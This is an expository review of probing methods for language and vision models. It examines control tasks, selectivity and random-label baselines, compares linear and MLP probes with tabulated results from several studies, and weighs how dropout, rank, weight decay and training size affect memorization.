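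Uneven labels also matter in *Cosine Misleads*, by Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026). They trained linear probes on the internal vectors of a vision-language model to predict the correct answers to multiple-choice questions about images. Citing the 2019 paper, they gave each question a random letter from A to D and kept it fixed. But fixing the letter makes no difference because each question occurs only once in the data, so every held-out question is new to the probe and its random letter is unpredictable.

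Selectivity was above 25 points at the position where the model produces its answer, in all five versions of the model. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the accuracy isn't just due to the probe's capacity, but this kind of control cannot show that. Each vector has 2,048 numbers, and each probe trained on only about 153 questions. With so many more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can generally fit any training labels, and its held-out control accuracy would still be close to chance.

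The correct answer is A for 71 of the 191 questions, so a probe that always chooses A gets 37% right, 12 points more than the expected control accuracy. At an earlier position, where selectivity was below 10 points, four of the five versions scored less than 37%. At the answer position, accuracy on held-out questions ranged from 48.7% to 69.1%. These scores are all above 37%, which is good evidence that a linear probe can read the answer there. The random-letter control adds little to that evidence.

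Other studies use the same procedure as a simple check on the experiment. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models questions with retrieved documents. They trained linear probes to tell whether the documents were sufficient to answer the question, insufficient or contradictory, then repeated the training with shuffled labels. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) trained probes to tell whether a vision-language model had received a real picture or a black image. For the control, they took the vectors of 1,000 real pictures and randomly labeled half of them 0 and half 1.

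| Study | Unit with its own random label | Real-task accuracy | Control accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | 16 measurements in a time series | 64.2% | 25.3% | 25% |
| Huq and colleagues | a question with its documents | 69–91% | 33.2% | 33.3% |
| Hong and Quan | a picture | at least 99% | 47.8–48.6% | 50% |

The first row gives the average for the three main properties after PatchTST's first layer.

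Hong and Quan use a random split of pictures as a control to answer the objection that a probe might separate any two kinds of input. This split cannot test the objection, because both halves contain the same kind of pictures. A better test would compare pictures that differ systematically in some irrelevant way, such as indoor and outdoor scenes. Huq and colleagues used shuffled labels as a control, but they also made a more informative comparison by training a classifier on the words of the questions and documents, without any internal vectors. It reached only 35.6%, so simple differences in vocabulary do not explain the probes' success.

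Random labels drawn separately for each example are still useful for finding mistakes. Control accuracy can rise above chance if some examples appear in both the training and test sets with the same labels, or if the labels leak into the inputs. Accuracy at chance is evidence against such errors, but it doesn't show how much the probe can memorize.

### Shuffled labels scored on the training data

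Shuffled labels do measure a probe's capacity if the researcher scores the probe on its training examples. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) train a probe on shuffled labels and use its training accuracy as a measure of its complexity. Like the image networks trained on random labels, the probe can only do much better than chance by fitting individual examples.

On the multiple-choice questions about images, this measure would probably give a training accuracy near 100%, while held-out accuracy on the same random labels would be about 25%. The high training accuracy would show that the probe had ample capacity to memorize the random labels.

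Training accuracy on shuffled labels and accuracy on the control task measure different abilities. A probe that fits shuffled tags in the Penn Treebank must learn a separate label for each of hundreds of thousands of tokens, including different labels for two occurrences of "the". The control task requires only one label per word type, but the probe must recognize that word in new sentences. A probe could do poorly on shuffled labels and still memorize enough words to score well on the control task.

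Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues plot accuracy against complexity instead of subtracting the training accuracy from the real-task accuracy. They look for probes for which no other probe is both more accurate and less complex.

### Random labels for each position

Random labels can measure memorization on new examples if they are assigned to something that appears in both the training and held-out data. Token positions meet this condition in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, where probes predict which reasoning vectors will recover the answer in another run. The training and test sets contain different questions, but every chain of reasoning has a first token, a second token and so on. A probe that memorizes the random label of position 12 can therefore use it on a new question.

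The study measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen successful vector a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Chance is 0.5. These are the averages over 25 reasoning tasks, at one layer of each model:

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

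The probes do clearly better than chance when each position has one random label, so they can recognize positions to some extent and apply the memorized labels to new questions. Selectivity is 0.221 for Llama and 0.197 for Qwen. If each vector had received its own random label, the control score would have been about 0.5, and Llama's selectivity would have been about 0.336.

The control with shuffled real labels measures how much a probe gains from the actual success rate at each position. That gain is small, and selectivity against this control is higher, at 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. The same probe on the same vectors can therefore have different selectivities, depending on which shortcut the control allows.

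Two of the individual tasks also have nearly equal selectivity but different scores. For Llama, selectivity against the random position labels is 0.221 on Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth, and 0.219 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The real score is 0.917 on the puzzles and 0.773 on the math problems. The control scores differ by almost as much, at 0.696 and 0.554, so the probe is better at recognizing positions in the puzzles.

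The only negative selectivity at these layers is −0.021, for Qwen on questions about cause and effect. The real score is 0.524 and the control score is 0.545, both close to chance, whereas the probe with negative selectivity for dependency edges scored well on both tasks.

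## Linear and MLP probes compared

Hewitt and Liang found that a hidden layer barely changed a probe's accuracy on real part-of-speech tags but made it much better at memorizing random ones. They trained all of these probes on ELMo1 with default settings, meaning 1,000 hidden units for the MLPs, no dropout, no weight decay and the full training set. The table gives accuracies on the development text in percent, and selectivity in points:

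| Task | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | MLP-1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| | MLP-2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| | MLP-1 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| | MLP-2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Per 1,000 tokens, MLP-1 correctly predicts one more real tag and 216 more control labels than the linear probe. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain in real accuracy may come from the MLP's extra capacity. The linear probe also has the better error-reduction ratio, 0.90 compared with 0.63 for MLP-1.

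The linear probe also memorizes a great deal. If a probe guesses correctly 14% of the time on words whose control labels it has not learned, as in the earlier examples, the linear probe's control accuracy of 71.2% means that it has learned the labels for about 67% of the tokens. The figure for MLP-1 is about 92%.

On dependency edges, the MLPs are more accurate than the bilinear probe on the real task, by 3.3 points with one hidden layer and 4.9 with two. They are also less selective, but by much less than in tagging. The low selectivity of all three probes partly reflects the control task, which has only three rules to memorize instead of 45 tags.

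The paper's text and table disagree on the selectivity of the default probes. The text gives 16.7 for the bilinear probe and 1.3 for MLP-2, but the table lists those values for probes trained with a dropout of 0.4 and gives 6.6 and 1.9 for the defaults. Using the incorrect 16.7 would raise the bilinear probe's lead over MLP-1 from 7.3 points to 17.4.

A second set of results in the paper, for the same representation and default settings, gives some idea of how much the scores vary. In these results, the bilinear probe has an accuracy of 89.7% on the real task and a selectivity of 6.7, while MLP-1 has an accuracy of 92.5% and a selectivity of −1.0. Differences of a few tenths of a point therefore mean little, but this variation is far too small to explain the gap of more than 21 points between the linear probe and the MLPs in tagging.

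### Why a hidden layer helps memorization

Suppose the vector for one word lies exactly halfway between the vectors for two others. If a linear probe labels both outer words "noun", it must also label the middle word "noun", because each tag's score at the midpoint is the average of its scores at the two ends. This restriction does little harm in real tagging if nouns lie close together, but control labels are assigned at random, so the middle word may well need a different label.

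A hidden layer removes the restriction. Imagine that each word's vector is a single number x, and that the control labels are:

| Word | x | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| llama | 1 | noun |
| mango | 2 | adverb |
| river | 3 | noun |

No linear probe can label all three words correctly. An MLP can, with two hidden units, ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2). Its score for "adverb" is the first unit minus twice the second, and its score for "noun" is always 0.5. The adverb score is then 1 for "mango" and 0 for "llama" and "river", so the MLP gives each word its assigned label.

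ELMo's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, so a linear rule that divides points into two groups can fit any labels for up to 1,025 points in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). A linear probe can therefore memorize many labels, especially those of common words, which matter most for accuracy. It has no such guarantee for a vocabulary of 10,000 types, each of which also has many slightly different vectors.

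MLP-1 also has about 23 times as many weights as the linear tagger (1,024 × 1,000 + 1,000 × 45 = 1,069,000, against 45 × 1,024 = 46,080). Most of MLP-1's weights are in the first matrix, which training can adapt to the random labels, so the final scores no longer depend directly on the features ELMo provides. Pimentel and colleagues note that a single hidden layer can represent any function on a bounded set of inputs, though it may need very many units.

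A second hidden layer of 1,000 units adds another million weights but raises control accuracy in tagging by only 0.4 points. The gain is small because MLP-1 already memorizes most of the labels that can help on the held-out text.

### Two explanations for the gain on dependency edges

The MLPs' higher accuracy on dependency edges could mean that ELMo represents some syntax in a form that a bilinear probe cannot use. Hewitt and Liang draw this conclusion and suggest that a researcher might therefore sometimes choose an MLP, while adjusting its settings to make it more selective. But the MLPs might also be better at learning to predict each word's parent from simpler information, such as the identities of the word and its neighbors.

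The number of weights matters less here than in tagging. The full bilinear matrix has 1,024 × 1,024 weights, or about 1.05 million, while MLP-1 has about 2.05 million. The probes differ more in the kind of function they compute than in size.

A bilinear probe multiplies entries of the two tokens' vectors together, whereas an MLP can relate the vectors only through its ReLU. Without the ReLU, the score for a pair would be the sum of one term for the candidate parent and another for the token that needs a parent. The second term would be the same for every candidate and so wouldn't affect the choice, and the probe would pick the same parent for every token in the sentence. An MLP is therefore not an extension of a bilinear probe, and its higher accuracy could come from a better match to the way ELMo represents syntax.

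Control accuracy does not show which of the two explanations is correct. It measures how well a probe memorizes one fixed rule per word, such as "attach to first". Such rules do not solve the real task, because the same word can have parents in different places. A probe with high control accuracy therefore may or may not be good at working out syntax from simpler features.

An untrained network provides a more direct comparison. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's bottom-layer word vectors through an LSTM with random weights. They call the result Proj0. Replacing the bilinear probe with MLP-1 had these effects on accuracy:

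| Representation | Bilinear | MLP-1 | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proj0 | 79.9% | 86.5% | 6.6 points | 33% |
| ELMo1 | 89.7% | 92.5% | 2.8 points | 27% |

The random LSTM (Proj0) has learned nothing about how words combine, yet the MLP's gain over the linear probe is at least as large on Proj0 as on ELMo1. The gain on ELMo1 therefore need not come from syntax that ELMo learned. This favors the explanation based on the probe's capacity, but ELMo1 may still encode some syntax nonlinearly, since its gain could have a different source from the gain on Proj0.

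Later work found evidence of nonlinear encoding using a related kind of probe, the structural probe, which learns a linear transformation of word vectors so that the distance between two words matches their distance in the syntax tree. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the linear version with a nonlinear one that has exactly the same number of parameters. With regularization, the nonlinear probe did significantly better in all six languages they tested, and they concluded that at least part of the syntactic knowledge is encoded nonlinearly. Extra parameters cannot explain the improvement, but two probes with the same number of parameters may still differ in how much they can memorize or compute.

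*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from sequences of earlier moves. It compares linear and MLP probes trained to recover whether each square was empty, black or white. MLP probes made far fewer errors than linear ones on the trained network, but did almost no better on a randomized network, where their error rate stayed around 26%. The MLP probes' advantage therefore depended on something the network had learned.

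The network nevertheless represented the board linearly. The blog post *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* recounts that Neel Nanda later found that linear probes work if the labels are "empty", "my piece" and "their piece", from the point of view of the player about to move. To convert these labels into colors, a probe must also take into account whose turn it is. "My piece" means black on Black's turn and white on White's, so a weighted sum cannot do the conversion, but an MLP can. The MLP probe's success was a sign of real information in the network, but the probe itself had computed the colors that the researchers asked about.

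Similarly, for dependency edges, ELMo might represent facts about phrases or neighboring words in a simple form, from which an MLP computes the parent positions annotated in the Treebank. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) argues that researchers should ask which families of nonlinear probes are justified, because a probe with unlimited capacity can succeed by doing the computation itself.

### The errors that each kind of probe makes

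Hewitt and Liang also looked at whether selective and unselective probes make different mistakes. They trained ten linear probes and ten MLP-1 probes on part-of-speech tagging, all with default settings. For each kind, they combined the results into a table of how often the probes mistook each tag for every other tag. They then examined the differences between the two tables by hand.

The MLPs were slightly better on many tags, and their largest advantage was in telling adjectives from nouns inside noun phrases. In "rental equipment", the Treebank labels "rental" an adjective. The MLPs also tagged it as an adjective, while the linear probes tagged it as a noun. This distinction is subtle because English nouns often modify other nouns. The MLPs might have used context better, but they could also have memorized which words the annotators tended to label as adjectives. The error study does not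 show which explanation is correct.

The linear probes were substantially better at recognizing singular proper nouns. The MLPs often labeled them as plural when they ended in "-s", as in "Environmental Systems Co.", "Cara Operations Co." and "Dataproducts". The Treebank labels "Systems" here as singular because it is part of a company's name.

To explain this error, Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that an MLP may detect signs that a word is plural and signs that it is a proper noun, then combine them into "plural proper noun", even if the representation makes no such distinction. A linear probe would be less able to do this. If they are right, the MLP, which is less selective, gives a less faithful picture of the representation.

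Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that the more selective probes misinterpret the representation more often, since the MLPs are more accurate overall. They attribute these mistakes to using too simple a probe and recommend using the most accurate one available to reduce the risk, as they do for probing in general.

This evidence does not strongly support either argument. The linear probe's accuracy is 97.2% and the MLP's is 97.3%, which means about 280 and 270 errors in 10,000 tokens. This difference is too small to show that one kind of probe reflects ELMo more faithfully. In addition, accuracy measures agreement with the Treebank, not faithfulness to ELMo. A probe could match the annotators more closely by learning their conventions from its training labels.

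The hypothesis about plural names has a gap as well, because a linear probe can combine the same two signs. Let p be 1 for a word that looks plural and 0 otherwise, and let q be 1 for a word that looks like a proper noun and 0 otherwise. Consider these scores:

| Tag | Score |
|---|---|
| Singular common noun | 0 |
| Plural common noun | 2p − 1 |
| Singular proper noun | 2q − 1 |
| Plural proper noun | 2p + 2q − 2 |

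The right tag has the highest score for every combination of p and q. When both are 1, for example, the scores are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the word is labeled a plural proper noun. A linear probe could therefore make the same mistake with "Systems". Real vectors are less tidy, and the MLP may still detect these signs more easily, but Hewitt and Liang did not test the hypothesis directly. One could test it by measuring how well each probe detects a final "-s" in proper nouns, and whether removing that information from the vectors corrects the MLP's errors.

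### Newer models and other languages

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani repeated the comparison on 25 models, from BERT Base to Llama 3.1 8B, and in six languages: English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. They probed for each word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, or dictionary form, which is "walk" for both "walks" and "walked". For the control task, they gave each word form a random label.

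Their linear probe uses ridge regression, which fits the correct labels while penalizing large weights. If the rows of X are the training vectors and each row of Y has a one in the column for the correct label and zeros elsewhere, the weights are

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix and λ = 0.01 sets the strength of the penalty. The probe predicts the label with the highest score. The MLP has one hidden layer with only 64 units. Li and Subramani trained it step by step, for at most 100 passes through the data, and stopped early based on its loss on separate validation text.

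To compare the probes at each layer, they define the linear separability gap:

gap = selectivity of the MLP − selectivity of the linear probe.

A negative gap means that the linear probe is more selective. Averaging their results for the 19 English models, halfway through each model's layers, gives these scores:

| Property | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Linear | 96.8% | 43.7% | 53.0 points |
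| | MLP | 96.8% | 51.4% | 45.4 points |
| Lexeme | Linear | 73.3% | 59.4% | 13.9 points |
| | MLP | 82.9% | 73.8% | 9.2 points |

The average gap is −7.6 points for inflection and −4.7 for lexemes. At this depth, the linear probe was more selective in 17 of the 19 models for inflection and in all 19 for lexemes. Because of rounding, some selectivities differ by 0.1 from the difference between the accuracies shown.

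Li and Subramani interpret a negative gap as a sign that the MLP's extra capacity captures spurious correlations instead of linguistic structure. The inflection results only partly support this. Both probes are right about 97% of the time on the real labels, so the gap comes entirely from the control task. The gap shows that the MLP can memorize more, but not that it relied on memorization to predict real inflections. For lexemes, the MLP gains 9.7 points on the real task and 14.4 on the control task, so memorization could account for the whole improvement, though some of it may come from nonlinear features.

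Besides the hidden layer, these probes differ in their training methods and penalties. The number of possible answers determines which probe has more weights. Llama 3.1 8B has vectors of 4,096 numbers, so for the eight English inflection categories the linear probe has about 33,000 weights and the MLP 263,000. If all 7,848 English lexemes are possible answers, the linear probe has about 32 million weights and the MLP only 0.76 million. The MLP still has the higher control accuracy for lexemes in the middle of this model, at 77.8% against 65.0%, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how much a probe will memorize.

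There are several exceptions to the general pattern:

| Model, language and property | Depth | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, English inflection | 50% | Linear | 95.9% | 37.0% | 58.9 points |
| | | MLP | 95.6% | 30.9% | 64.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Turkish lexeme | 50% | Linear | 87.8% | 87.5% | 0.3 points |
| | | MLP | 63.9% | 51.1% | 12.8 points |
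| Goldfish Russian, Russian lexeme | 75% | Linear | 71.0% | 53.5% | 17.5 points |
| | | MLP | 73.2% | 52.9% | 20.3 points |

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the MLP memorized less than the linear probe. The largest values in this model's middle layers reach about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. Values this large can make an MLP hard to train, which might explain the MLP's low control accuracy.

Li and Subramani take the positive gaps in Turkish as cases where an MLP can extract additional selective information. In the Qwen2.5-7B example, however, the MLP's real accuracy is almost 24 points lower than the linear probe's, and the MLP is more selective only because its control accuracy is lower by even more. The result for Goldfish Russian, a small model trained only on Russian, is better evidence for nonlinear information because the MLP has higher real accuracy and slightly lower control accuracy.

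### Why selectivity for lexemes is low

Selectivity for lexemes is close to zero in many of these results, even where accuracy on the real task is high. Li and Subramani conclude that the high accuracy in early layers mostly reflects surface correlations. But the lexeme task also keeps selectivity low, because a word's form almost determines its lexeme.

If every lexeme had only one form, the real task would give each word form its own label. As in the control task, learning one word's label would reveal nothing about any other word's label. A probe would have to memorize the words in both tasks, so its selectivity would be about zero however well the model represented meaning or grammar.

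Chinese is close to this case, with 11,237 word forms for 11,184 lexemes in the data. The linear probes' selectivity for Chinese lexemes stays within about 0.3 points of zero at every depth reported, while their accuracy on the real labels ranges from 67% to 98%. In languages with more forms per lexeme, a probe can benefit from features that the forms share. If the vectors for "walk" and "walked" are similar, learning the lexeme of one helps the probe predict the lexeme of the other. The similarity doesn't help it predict their control labels, because those are assigned at random.

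The results for the linear probe halfway through Qwen2.5-7B mostly follow this pattern:

| Language | Forms per lexeme | Real accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.00 | 84.4% | −0.1 points |
| German | 1.32 | 81.1% | 10.4 points |
| English | 1.49 | 76.9% | 12.1 points |
| French | 1.77 | 80.1% | 14.5 points |
| Russian | 2.86 | 83.4% | 21.8 points |
| Turkish | 3.09 | 87.8% | 0.3 points |

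Turkish is the clear exception. It has the most forms per lexeme but by far the smallest dataset, with 20,881 words compared with 193,320 in Russian. The linear probe gets 87.5% of the Turkish control labels right, so it can memorize most of the words without relying on features that their forms share.

Inflection is more like part-of-speech tagging because thousands of word forms share a few labels, which leaves much more room for high selectivity. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the far larger number of possible answers for lexemes could explain part of the difference between the two tasks.

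## Dropout, rank and other limits on the probe

A researcher can limit how much a probe memorizes without changing the kind of probe, for example by making it smaller or training it on less text. Hewitt and Liang tested five such limits on probes of ELMo1. Starting from the default settings, they tried these values:

| Limit | Default | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Rank or hidden size, tagging | 1,000 | 2, 4, 10, 45 |
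| Rank or hidden size, dependency edges | 1,000 | 5, 10, 50, 100 |
| Dropout | 0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Training sentences | 39,832 | 4,000, 400 |
| Weight decay | 0 | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 |
| Maximum training steps (early stopping) | 100,000 | 50,000, 25,000, 12,500, 6,000, 3,000, 1,500 |

Hewitt and Liang found that three limits could raise selectivity while keeping accuracy on the real task high: a small rank or hidden layer, weight decay and, in tagging, less training text. None did so over a broad range of values. Dropout did not reliably make MLP probes more selective, and early stopping made little difference in tagging.

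### Why a small generalization gap is not enough

Researchers usually limit a classifier to prevent overfitting, in which its accuracy is much higher on its training data than on new data. This difference is called the generalization gap. According to Hewitt's post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, the usual practice of limiting a probe to narrow this gap does not encourage selectivity.

One reason is that a probe can memorize a lot and still have a small gap. The lookup table described earlier only memorizes, and it gets all the control labels right on the training text and about 97.4% right on the held-out text, a gap of only 2.6 points. The label of "llama" is the same in both texts, so memorizing it helps equally in both.

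Narrowing the gap between training and held-out accuracy on the control task can even lower selectivity. Suppose an MLP gets 99% of the control labels right on the training text and 93% on the held-out text, and adding a limit changes these figures to 96% and 94%. The gap shrinks from six points to two, but held-out control accuracy rises by a point, so selectivity falls unless accuracy on the real task rises by at least as much. The limit stops the probe from fitting the peculiarities of individual tokens, so the probe recognizes word types more reliably in new sentences.

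The five limits also work in different ways. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, distinguish a probe's capacity, which determines the functions it can represent, from its bias, which makes training more likely to find some of those functions than others. A small rank or hidden layer reduces capacity. Weight decay, dropout and early stopping leave capacity unchanged, so a probe under these limits could still represent a function that memorizes thousands of labels. An experiment is needed to show whether training finds that function.

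### Rank and hidden size

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses. The linear tagger multiplies each ELMo vector by a matrix A with 45 rows and 1,024 columns. To limit its rank to ℓ, Hewitt and Liang write it as a product,

A = LR,

where L has 45 rows and ℓ columns, and R has ℓ rows and 1,024 columns. They train L and R instead of A. The scores are then L(Rhᵢ), so the probe first reduces the 1,024 numbers in hᵢ to ℓ numbers and then computes all 45 scores from those.

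A matrix with 45 rows has at most 45 independent rows, so its rank cannot exceed 45. The default value of 1,000 and the value of 45 therefore do not restrict the linear tagger, and only ranks 2, 4 and 10 do. At rank 45, the two factors together have 48,105 weights, slightly more than the original matrix's 46,080.

Even two numbers per word are enough, in principle, to distinguish 45 tags. R could place each word on a circle, with the tags' directions spaced 8 degrees apart. If each row of L points in its tag's direction, the highest score goes to the tag whose direction is closest to the word's. This works for real tags if the vectors of nouns, for example, share features that let R place them close together. For control labels, R would have to send thousands of unrelated words to the right slices of the circle, which a single linear map is unlikely to do.

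In the bilinear probe, the factorization turns the score for a pair into

hⱼᵀLRhᵢ = (Lᵀhⱼ) · (Rhᵢ).

The probe summarizes each token twice, once as a possible parent and once as a child, and compares the two kinds of summary. With ℓ = 50, it has 102,400 weights, about a tenth as many as the full matrix.

For MLPs, Hewitt and Liang set the number of hidden units to ℓ rather than keeping a large hidden layer and limiting the rank of its matrices. They reasoned that anyone who uses an MLP has to choose a hidden size, so results for different sizes would be more informative.

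The table below compares the default tagging probes with those Hewitt and Liang picked by hand for high selectivity and accuracy. Accuracies are percentages, and the weight counts exclude the constants.

| Probe | Weights | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no limit | 46,080 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 10,690 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP-1, 1,000 units | 1,069,000 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
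| MLP-1, 10 units | 10,690 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP-2, 10 units per layer | 10,790 | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

Removing 99% of MLP-1's weights lowers its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real task and by 12.2 points on the control task. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the usual MLP probes, which have hundreds of hidden units or 1,000, are much larger than necessary.

The small probes still memorize many of the labels. By the same estimate as before, the rank-10 linear probe has learned the labels of about 58% of the tokens, compared with about 67% for the unrestricted linear probe.

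The number of weights does not explain why the MLP memorizes more. The rank-10 linear probe and the 10-unit MLP-1 both multiply the vector by a matrix with 10 rows and then by one with 45 rows, so they have the same number of weights in these matrices. The main difference is that the MLP applies a ReLU between the two multiplications. Its control accuracy is 16.6 points higher than the rank-10 probe's, and also higher than that of the unrestricted linear probe, which has more than four times as many weights.

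This comparison assumes that the MLP had 10 hidden units, but one sentence in the paper gives the size as 45. In that case, MLP-1 had 48,105 weights, and the fair comparison is with the unrestricted linear probe, which has 46,080. The MLP still memorizes more, with 80.6% control accuracy against 71.2%, so the conclusion holds for either size.

### Dropout

Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers to zero during training, each with probability p, and stops doing so when the probe is tested. Hewitt and Liang applied it to the inputs of the linear and bilinear probes, and to both the inputs and the hidden layers of the MLPs. They describe it as the most popular way to regularize probes. With p = 0.4 and everything else at the default, they obtained these results:

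| Task | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity | Change from default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Linear | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | +3.8 |
| | MLP-1 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | −0.4 |
| | MLP-2 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 | −0.8 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 | +10.1 |
| | MLP-1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 | +1.4 |
| | MLP-2 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 | −0.6 |

Dropout made the linear and bilinear probes clearly more selective and failed only for the MLPs. It also made the bilinear probe more accurate on the real task. Hewitt and Liang limit the negative finding to MLPs in their abstract, but they are less careful when discussing the results, where they write that dropout raised selectivity for MLP-1 on dependency edges "but for no others". That is true only among the MLPs.

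The bilinear probe is an exception to their claim that hand-picked settings led to considerably higher selectivity than dropout in all cases. Its selectivity is 7.9 points with the hand-picked setting and 16.7 with dropout, and the hand-picked setting is only 0.6 points more accurate on the real task. A researcher who wanted a selective bilinear probe would do better to use dropout.

For the MLPs, the changes in selectivity are small. Two runs with the same settings can differ by a few tenths of a point, so the results are weak evidence that dropout makes tagging MLPs less selective, but much better evidence that it doesn't make them substantially more selective. Hewitt and Liang also found no consistent improvement in tagging at other dropout values from 0.2 to 0.8. On dependency edges, a dropout of 0.6 improved the selectivity of MLP-2 but not of MLP-1.

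Hewitt and Liang do not explain why dropout affects linear probes and MLPs differently. One possibility is that dropout acts on a linear probe much like a penalty on large weights. The effect is easiest to work out for a probe that predicts a single number y from inputs xᵢ with weights wᵢ and minimizes the squared error. If training divides the surviving inputs by 1 − p to keep their average size the same, the expected error is

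(y − Σ wᵢxᵢ)² + (p / (1 − p)) Σ wᵢ²xᵢ².

The first term is the ordinary error, and the second penalizes large weights. The factor p / (1 − p) is 0.67 for a dropout of 0.4 and 4 for a dropout of 0.8. The 2019 probes predict probabilities instead of a single number, so the formula is only a rough guide to them. But giving different labels to words with similar vectors generally requires large weights, so such a penalty could well reduce accuracy on the control task more than on the real one.

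This effect may not occur in an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, because it has more units than it needs. With a dropout of 0.4, about 600 units remain active at each step, and with 0.8 about 200 do. An MLP with only 10 units can reach a control accuracy of about 80%. A large MLP could therefore store each word's label in many units, so that losing some of them has little effect on control accuracy.

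Dropout may also help an MLP recognize words. Each time "llama" occurs in training, the probe receives a different part of its vector, so it has to learn to identify the word from that part. That could make it better at recognizing "llama" in a new sentence, where the vector is slightly different. Control accuracy rose with dropout for all four MLPs, by 0.1 to 1.5 points. Both explanations are conjectures, but a researcher could test the first by adding dropout to an MLP with 10 hidden units. If dropout does little harm to large MLPs because they have spare units, control accuracy should fall much more in the small one.

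*The Secret Sharer* (2018) reports a similar result for a different kind of memorization, measuring how much a language model unintentionally memorizes from its training data. One experiment trained models on 5% of the data with dropout rates from 0% to 90%, using ten models for each rate to average out noise. Dropout did not significantly reduce memorization, and rates above 30% made the models less accurate on new text. The parallel is loose because those networks were learning to predict text, while a probe learns labels for words that may occur thousands of times.

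### Less training text

Zhang and Bowman had cut the training data for probes to separate trained encoders from untrained ones. Hewitt and Liang borrowed the idea, expecting a probe to need fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorize labels. In tagging, reducing the 39,832 training sentences to about 10% or 1% raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy on the real task. In predicting dependency edges, the reduction significantly lowered accuracy on the real task.

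Part of the selectivity gain in tagging must come from test words that no longer occur in the training text. A larger share of these words lowers the maximum possible control accuracy, so selectivity can rise even if the probe still memorizes the label of every word in the training text.

Such an increase has some meaning, because the probe can't have memorized the real tags of words missing from its training text. Its accuracy on those words must come from something else. But the increase does not show that the probe has become worse at memorizing. A researcher could test that by computing control accuracy only on held-out words that also occur in the smaller training set.

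Smaller training sets also make selectivity less certain. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, apply a standard result from learning theory to probes. With n training examples, the accuracy of the probe that does best on the training data should differ from that of the best possible probe of its kind by at most

B = √(2 log(2|F| / δ) / n),

except with probability δ. Here |F| is the number of different probes that the training could produce. Selectivity is a difference between two accuracies, each with its own error, so Zhu and colleagues double the bound to 2B. Because B shrinks with the square root of n, a researcher needs four times as many examples to get the same guarantee for selectivity as for a single accuracy. Cutting the training text to a hundredth makes the bound ten times as wide.

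The bound is less useful for calculating a margin of error. For vectors of 4,096 numbers and 65,536 training examples, Zhu and colleagues obtain a bound of 3.9 percentage points for one accuracy, which would mean 7.8 points for selectivity. However, they count 2³² × 4,097 possible probes, whereas a probe with 4,097 weights that can each take 2³² values has (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷ possible settings. With the larger count, the bound for a single accuracy is about 167 points, which guarantees nothing. Training probes on several different samples of 400 sentences would give a more practical estimate of the uncertainty.

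### Weight decay and early stopping

Weight decay adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the squares of the weights. The penalty may discourage memorization because a probe needs large weights to separate similar vectors. In the earlier example of an MLP that memorizes three words, "llama", "mango" and "river" were at 1, 2 and 3 on a line. If they were at 1, 1.1 and 1.2 instead, the score for "adverb" would have to be

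10 ReLU(x − 1) − 20 ReLU(x − 1.1)

to give the same results as before. Its weights are ten times as large. Words with similar vectors often have the same part of speech, so the real task requires fewer distinctions of this kind.

Hewitt and Liang found weight decay especially useful for dependency edges. These are the probes they picked by hand for that task:

| Probe | Setting | Real | Control | Selectivity | Default selectivity |
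|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | Weight decay 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 | 6.6 |
| MLP-1 | Weight decay 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 | −0.7 |
| MLP-2 | 50 hidden units or weight decay 0.1 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

The effect is clearest for MLP-1, which loses 8.7 points on the control task and 1.8 on the real one. The 1.8-point loss drops MLP-1 below the bilinear probe in accuracy, and the bilinear probe is also more selective. MLP-2 is still the most accurate of the three, but its selectivity rises by only 1.1 points, and its accuracy on the real task falls by the same amount.

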